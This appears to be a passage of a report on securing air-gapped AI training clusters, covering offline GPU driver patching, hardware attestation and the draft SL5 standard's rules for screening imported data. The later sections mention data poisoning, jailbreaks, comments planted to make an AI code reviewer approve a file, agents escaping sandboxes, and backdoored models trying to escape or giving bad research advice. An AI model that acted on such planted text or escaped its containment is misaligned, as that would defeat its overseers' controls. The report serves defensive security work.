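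NVIDIA's workaround for the 2025 flaw was to turn off the faulty hook, which let containers with newer CUDA versions run on machines with older drivers. A cluster that depended on the hook would have had to update its drivers as well, or stop using its newest containers.

Security updates can also bring unrelated changes. ThreatCluster's *Linuxsecurity SUSE and openSUSE Release Critical nvidia-container-toolkit Update* describes one that moved users to version 1.18.0, which changed the toolkit's default way of describing GPUs to containers.

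#### A site with five driver versions

The forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* describes an isolated site for a financial company with 11 servers, 55 GPUs and five driver versions. Before starting the offline transfer and approval process, the site's operator asked NVIDIA exactly which driver version each server needed to address a May 2026 driver flaw.

Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* lists 535.309.01 and 580.159.03 as the fixed Linux versions for another driver flaw, apparently from the same bulletin. If the same releases fixed both flaws, three of the servers were already safe and seven needed a newer driver from the series they were using. The last server used a driver from the short-lived 575 series, so it would probably have had to move to another series.

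Four of the seven were on the 535 series, which NVIDIA was due to stop supporting in June 2026. Updating them within that series would have solved the immediate problem, but the next fix would require moving to 580 or later. Running fewer driver series also gives a laboratory fewer combinations to import and test.

### An offline update, step by step

Suppose a laboratory needs a new driver for servers with eight H100s each.

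1. On the low side, staff compare the bulletin with their inventory and choose a version. They download the driver, the matching Fabric Manager, any required firmware and the release notes, and check the publisher's signatures.
2. The files pass through the staging area and into the internal repository in the same way as the PyTorch packages.
3. Engineers install the new versions in a copy of the disk image from which the servers start. They keep the old image.
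4. They start a few spare servers of each hardware type from the new image. They run NVIDIA's diagnostics, start containers and train a small model across several servers.
5. The job scheduler drains the first batch of servers. It sends them no new jobs and waits until existing ones finish or save their progress.
6. Staff install any firmware, restart the servers from the new image and confirm the version of every component.
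7. Each server repeats a short test calculation before it accepts jobs. If too many fail, staff stop the update and return the batch to the old image.

The diagnostics have to match too. In NVIDIA's offline instructions, for example, the main diagnostic package is numbered like a 580-series driver, and there are separate files for Arm and x86 machines. NVIDIA's upload script for one component skips container images that the private registry already has. If a vendor reissued a corrected image under its old label, the script might leave the flawed one in place, so staff should compare digests as well as labels.

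#### Checking numerical results

A driver or library with a calculation error could spoil a training run without causing a crash. Staff can detect such an error by training a small model on fixed data before and after the update and comparing the results.

The results need not be identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so

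(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.

A new library may add numbers in a different order and produce slightly different results without being wrong. Engineers can run the old version several times with different random seeds to see how much the training loss normally varies, then investigate if the new version's loss falls outside that range. If only the driver changes and the job uses settings that fix the order of calculations, the results should usually match exactly, so comparing them is a much more sensitive test.

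#### Keeping a way back

Going back to an old disk image takes one restart, but firmware is harder to reverse. Some devices block older firmware so that attackers cannot bring back a known flaw. Staff should check for this before the update, and test firmware that cannot be reversed for longer on spare servers. Other firmware can be reversed only with a special tool or a part from the manufacturer, which the laboratory should have inside the isolated environment before the update starts.

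### What it costs to update 10,000 servers

A cluster of 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each has 80,000 GPUs. If every server is down for one hour, the laboratory loses 80,000 GPU-hours, worth $160,000 at $2 each. If staff update 200 servers (2%) at a time, the 50 batches take 50 hours.

That is a small share of the cluster's capacity. Each update takes about 0.011% of the 8,760 hours in a year, and monthly updates would take about 0.14%.

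The cost can be much higher when one training run uses nearly the whole cluster. Suppose the run uses 9,800 servers and the other 200 are spares. Staff update the spares, swap them in for 200 old servers, update those, and continue. That takes 49 swaps, and each swap requires the run to restart from its last saved state. If a restart takes ten minutes, the loss is

49 × 9,800 × 8 × (10 ÷ 60) ≈ 640,000 GPU-hours,

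eight times the cost of the update itself. Stopping the run once and updating everything together would cost only about 93,000 GPU-hours, including the restart. But if the new driver had a fault that the tests missed, the whole cluster would stand idle until staff reversed it.

Large runs restart often because hardware fails. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 80,000 would stop about 38 times a day. Staff could swap in updated servers at those stops and finish the update in two or three days with almost no extra restarts. Old and new drivers would run side by side until then, so the tests have to cover that mixture. This is probably the best method for most driver updates. Switch software may still need a full stop, because the GPUs on both sides of a switch depend on it.

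### Hardware attestation without the vendor's servers

After an update, the laboratory wants evidence that each GPU is running the intended firmware. Malicious software on the server could report a false version number, so hardware attestation uses a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

The laboratory's checking program sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and hashes of its firmware and configuration. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The program verifies the signature, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the device's certificates, and compares the hashes with the manufacturer's reference values.

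NVIDIA's tools normally fetch the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA's servers. An isolated laboratory has to import them, along with similar data for the servers' main processors. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the main processor, so checking the GPU alone is not enough.

| Item to import | What it is for | When staff need a new one |
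|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' root certificates | Confirm that a genuine device signed the report | Rarely, mainly with new hardware |
| Reference values for the driver and GPU firmware | Give the hashes that the report should contain | Before each update |
| Revocation data | Identifies withdrawn keys and certificates | Regularly, because it expires |
| Certificates and security data for the main processors | Verify the processor's own report | After firmware updates; Intel's security data also expires after about 30 days |

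Staff should import the reference values with the update, since otherwise a correctly updated server will fail its check. AMD's server processors also need a new certificate after each firmware update, because their signing key depends on the firmware version. AMD issues these certificates for individual chips, and somebody has to request them by serial number. The laboratory can record the serial numbers when it buys the servers, so that no list has to leave the cluster later.

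If revocation data arrives late, a strict checking program would reject every device once the old data expired and stop the cluster, while a lenient one would keep accepting a device whose key had been stolen. A laboratory with weekly transfers could accept data for a few days past its expiry date and raise an alarm during that time.

Attestation also doesn't show that the firmware is safe. A driver with a known flaw will pass as long as its reference values are on the accepted list, so staff should remove those values once no server uses that driver. A GPU's report does not cover the container toolkit, which runs on the host, so the laboratory needs separate measurements of the host's software to check it. Thiergart and colleagues add that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats commercial GPUs are meant to withstand.

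### How long can a patch wait?

The forum poster from the isolated site also asked whether patching was necessary, because the flaw had a "local" attack vector. This means an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. Researchers, imported packages and AI agents all run code on a training cluster, so isolation alone is not a reason to skip the patch.

OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing in the United States, advised its members after the May bulletin to start by updating GPU machines that are shared or run outside code. A laboratory should probably also prioritize machines that run code written by AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider threat, and the software meant to contain agents has flaws too. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed a flaw with a severity score of 9.9 that let programs escape from its OpenShell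 sandbox, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

#### Are flaws appearing faster?

NVIDIA's May 2026 driver bulletin listed fixes for 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The September bulletin listed eight times as many. Security NEXT reported 327 fixes in one August release of Google's Chrome browser, compared with a few dozen at most in a typical 2025 release, and in November it reported almost 800 in Dell's network operating system. AI-assisted searching is a likely explanation for so many fixes at once, though a company can also save up fixes or change how it counts them.

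Several people may now find the same flaw independently. huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*, a page where researchers submit flaws for rewards, lists a container escape, reported on May 22, 2026, that involved a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The site marked the report as a duplicate. The flaw resembles one that NVIDIA disclosed 40 days later and may be the same one. If two researchers found it before the patch, an attacker could have too.

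Attack code sometimes appears before a fix. Paganini's *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (2026) reported that in September a researcher using the name Chaotic Eclipse published code for an unpatched memory flaw in NVIDIA software. The same month, The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) described public code that could take over a host from inside a container while Ubuntu 26.04 still had no patch. Once a patch appears, an AI agent can study it for clues to the flaw, as LiteLLM warned after its own compromise.

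The discovery of flaws in the toolkit has clearly sped up more than recorded attacks on it. OffSeq's search found no attacks on the July flaw in four and a half months. As of October 26, 2026, GCVE showed an estimated 3.3% chance that the 2025 flaw would be exploited within 30 days. Attack code for that flaw has been public since July 2025. These figures are only mildly reassuring for an AI laboratory, because they rely mostly on attacks that somebody saw and reported, and an attack inside an isolated cluster might never become public.

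#### Counting the days

For the July flaw, the fixed version was available from NVIDIA at once, but Amazon did not release it for its own version of Linux until July 20, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). A laboratory that waited for Amazon's package, then up to seven days for a weekly transfer, three days for tests and just over two for installation, could have taken

19 + 7 + 3 + 2 = 31 days.

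Importing NVIDIA's own package would have cut this to 12 days, and a special transfer on the day of disclosure would have cut it to about five. The 14-day delay that suits ordinary packages would do more harm than good here, provided staff verify NVIDIA's signature and test the update. The SolarWinds case showed that a signed vendor update can still be malicious, so the update should go first to servers that hold no important models.

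The laboratory can reduce the danger while it waits. For a flaw that depends on a malicious container image, it can allow only images that its own staff built and signed. Wiz suggests limiting who can use the toolkit, restricting network access to the systems that manage containers, and watching their logs for unusual activity. These measures leave fewer people and programs able to exploit the flaw, but they do not remove it.

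#### A second barrier

Wiz recommends that shared systems never rely on containers alone and add a stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so a container escape gives the attacker access to only that machine. But virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a virtual machine could read its host's memory in live sandboxes run by the cloud company Vercel, though researchers took full control of a host only in laboratory tests.

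Some weaknesses are in the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so rapidly that nearby bits change. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that got past the error correction in a workstation GPU's memory and took over the host. Large training GPUs use a different type of memory, so the attack may not work on them, but workstation cards are common in test machines. The safest place to run an agent's untested code is a separate set of servers that hold no valuable weights, because an attacker who gets past every software barrier there must still cross another network boundary.

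## The SL5 draft standard's import rules for AI laboratories

The draft SL5 standard would require AI laboratories to run untested code on separate servers, away from their most valuable models. It also sets rules for everything a laboratory brings in from outside, including training data.

The name "SL5" comes from the security levels that RAND defined in 2024. Each level describes the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably keep from stealing its model weights.

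| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

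The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. Its six authors consulted security staff from several AI companies. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, which doesn't mean that either endorses the text. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

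Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that rival states would then have strong reasons to sabotage each other's work, and that a laboratory that lost weeks or months might never catch up. The draft therefore covers research secrets and the data that goes into models, as well as model weights. RAND's security levels rate only how well a laboratory protects its weights from theft, so they are a poor guide to the safety of its imports.

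Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. It consists of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls. Later versions are meant to add most of the ordinary controls, using the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold Secret data as a starting point.

### An isolated network with weight enclaves inside

The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks. It can still cover several sites joined by encrypted links, including a city office where researchers work. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

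The weight enclaves are inside this network. They hold the models that need level 5 protection and every system that works directly with their weights, including training systems. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Staff cannot write or edit code interactively there, and only tested and signed programs may run.

An enclave still exchanges code and results with the rest of the network, so malicious code that gets in could send the weights out. The draft addresses this with hardware that limits the speed of outgoing data. It doesn't specify the limit, but at one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take 93 days to leave. Any limit that lets useful results out will also let small secrets out. At the same speed, ten kilobytes of code would leave in less than a tenth of a second, and Thiergart points out that a valuable research idea may be only a few lines of code.

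### The inbound controls

| Subject | What the draft requires | What the laboratory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | All outside data waits in an area physically separate from internal systems, and only data that passes screening may leave it | How to move the data |
| Screening | Automated detectors check text, images, video, audio, code and structured data for attacks on AI models | Which detectors to use and how strict to make them |
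| Quarantine and review | Data that fails stays in quarantine, and people review data that the detectors flag or cannot process | Whether to review all of it or a sample |
| Records | Staff keep samples of detected attacks and record which detector version screened which data | When a new detector is good enough to justify screening again |
| Code in the enclaves | Only programs on an approved list may run, after testing and signing | How much testing each program needs |
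| Chip firmware | AI chips reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed | Nothing, because the chip enforces the rule |

These attacks are poisoned training data, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misread them). Data is screened whatever its intended use, but training data and code for the laboratory's infrastructure get stricter checks than lower-risk material.

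### A dataset, a research script and a GPU driver

A web dataset goes first to the staging area, where detectors check its documents. Documents that pass enter the SL5 Network, where researchers can filter and tokenize them. The dataset then has to enter an enclave for training, because training changes the weights. The draft does not require a second screening at the enclave, so a poisoned document that gets past the detectors can reach the model. A laboratory could screen the data again there with a different detector.

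An AI model inside the network might write a research script to test a new training method, in which case the script never crosses the outer boundary. The script can run without full human review if it runs in a confined environment outside the enclaves. To use the method on a protected model, staff must test and sign the script before moving it into an enclave. If a researcher finds a bug there, staff must test and sign the corrected script again. If this takes two hours each time, five successive corrections will take ten hours.

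A script downloaded from the internet starts in the staging area like any other outside data. The detectors also have to look for text meant to fool an AI code reviewer, such as a comment telling it to approve the file.

Different rules apply to different parts of a GPU driver update. The driver itself runs on the server's main processor, so staff must test it, sign it and add it to the enclave's approved list. The GPU checks new firmware against keys that the manufacturer built into the chip, and even an attacker with full control of the server cannot override this check. But someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could produce firmware that passes.

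The small programs that do calculations on the GPU need signatures too. This would complicate PyTorch's compile option, which creates new GPU programs while a job runs. The laboratory would have to compile and sign those programs in advance.

The draft also calls for GPUs that keep the server from reading their protected memory. A malicious driver could then stop a training run but could not read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial chips don't yet meet all these requirements. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not rely on the server's main processor, but list the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

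### Relying on unreliable detectors

The draft's obvious weakness is that it lets data in as soon as the data passes detectors that Thiergart and colleagues consider inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They list this among their three main uncertainties and ask readers for better detectors or for designs that depend less on detectors. In the meantime, they would require laboratories to fund detection research.

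This is reasonable for a first draft, because laboratories need outside data and an imperfect filter is better than none. A staging area also makes it easier to add a better filter later. But the draft sets no minimum performance for detectors, and how to test or certify them is also unresolved. A laboratory could install a poor detector, set a lenient threshold and still meet the written rule.

#### What human review can establish

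The draft is inconsistent about human review. Its overview says that data stays in the staging area until both automated detection and human review are complete. The detailed rules require review only for flagged data, and allow staff to review just a sample of it. They don't specify what should happen to flagged documents outside the sample.

Sampling would be a poor basis for releasing flagged documents. If detectors flag ten million documents and reviewers find no poison in a random 3,000, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the flagged documents are poisoned. That could still leave almost 10,000 poisoned documents, and 250 were enough in the 2025 experiment. For pretraining data, deleting everything the detectors flag is safer and avoids most of the review work.

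The draft also suggests using the sample to check how well the detectors work. Reviewers of flagged documents can find false alarms but not the poisoned documents that were never flagged. To measure how many the detectors miss, a laboratory could add 1,000 poisoned documents of its own to a copy of the data and count how many they find, though this would test only attacks the laboratory already knows how to make.

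#### Screening old data again

The rule on detector versions may be the most useful inbound control because it is based on the assumption that today's detectors will miss things. When a better detector appears, staff can find all the data that only older versions have checked.

A second screening is affordable if the detector is small. A language model performs about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads. A detector with one billion parameters would therefore need

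2 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^22 calculations

to read FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. On GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10^14 calculations per second, this takes about 21,000 GPU-hours. A hundred GPUs would finish in about nine days, at a cost of roughly $42,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A detector with 100 billion parameters would cost about $4.2 million.

The draft does not address what to do if the new detector finds poison in data that a model has already learned from. The laboratory would at least need a record of which models trained on which documents.

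Poisoned data that gets past the detectors could turn the model into an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions of the standard, but argue that defences against foreign states overlap substantially with those needed against models. For example, the enclaves and the limit on outgoing data would also hinder a backdoored model that tried to escape, though they would do less to stop it from quietly giving bad research advice.

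### Transfer devices, speed and patches

The draft prohibits external network connections but does not specify how approved data should cross from the staging area. Under the definition in NIST's glossary, data crosses an air gap only manually, which would rule out a data diode. If the task force wants to allow diodes or government-tested cross-domain devices, a later version should specify which ones and where, because laboratories need to know before they design their buildings.

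The draft's personnel rules would also apply to carrying drives in by hand. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter the protected areas unescorted, so a technician with a lower clearance would need an escort to deliver a driver update. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on model weights, but lets each laboratory decide whether to require the same for imports.

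The draft standard doesn't set a minimum transfer or screening speed either. This is less of a problem, because laboratories import very different amounts of data. But training data gets stricter screening, so the largest imports will probably also be the slowest to check, and a laboratory under pressure could speed them up by weakening its screening thresholds. The laboratory should set those thresholds before a training run and require a second person to approve any change.

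The lack of a patch deadline is more serious, although the ordinary controls in later versions may set one. NIST's catalogue lets each organisation choose its own deadline. The finished SL5 standard would build on FedRAMP High, a US standard for government cloud services that has traditionally allowed 30 days. A laboratory that waited for Amazon's package to fix the July 2026 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit could have missed that limit by a day. Even 30 days is a long time to leave a known flaw on machines that run code written by AI agents. The draft also has no fast route for urgent fixes, so a detector's false alarm could delay one until a person reviewed it.

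### Objections to the levels

One objection is that a laboratory's security level is hard to determine. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed recent RAND assessments because RAND lacked access to the company's internal systems. Import controls would be especially hard for an outsider to judge because the detectors, thresholds and review records are internal. The draft would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but it also raises the question of whether such self-assessment provides meaningful assurance.

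The burden on laboratories is another concern, including for the task force. Thiergart warned in 2025 that government-style separation of information would slow AI research too much, and that US clearance procedures take too long for the industry. It was also unclear whether a laboratory at level 5 could still offer its models to customers. The draft's separate enclaves are partly meant to keep the strictest rules away from everyday research.

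In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend more security standards and audits for AI companies. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that the company could benefit. Two of the three also appear in the SL5 draft's acknowledgements. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The paper also ranks priorities using the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Screening incoming data is not among the ten areas they considered most important, so the detection research that the draft depends on may struggle to attract money.

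### Adoption by laboratories

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The estimates come from different people, but they suggest slow progress.

Faisal reports that Anthropic, in an August 2026 risk report, treated sophisticated insiders and states using chains of unknown flaws as outside the scope of its current protections. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, met the standard needed to stop them. By that account, no leading laboratory was training at level 5.

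A laboratory can still adopt parts of the design earlier. OpenAI moved to a cached web in October 2026, which resembles the draft's approach because internet material now arrives in batches that staff could screen. But OpenAI's training environment keeps a few outside connections, which the SL5 Network would not allow.

Several proposals would give governments a larger role. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach SL5. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should take responsibility for the security of leading laboratories rather than leave it to the companies. Governments could also help with imports, because intelligence agencies may know about compromised suppliers before the public does.

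The 2028–2029 target may be too late for the laboratories the task force most wants to protect. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project page from the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that without a change of course, automated AI research will probably arrive before level 5 security.
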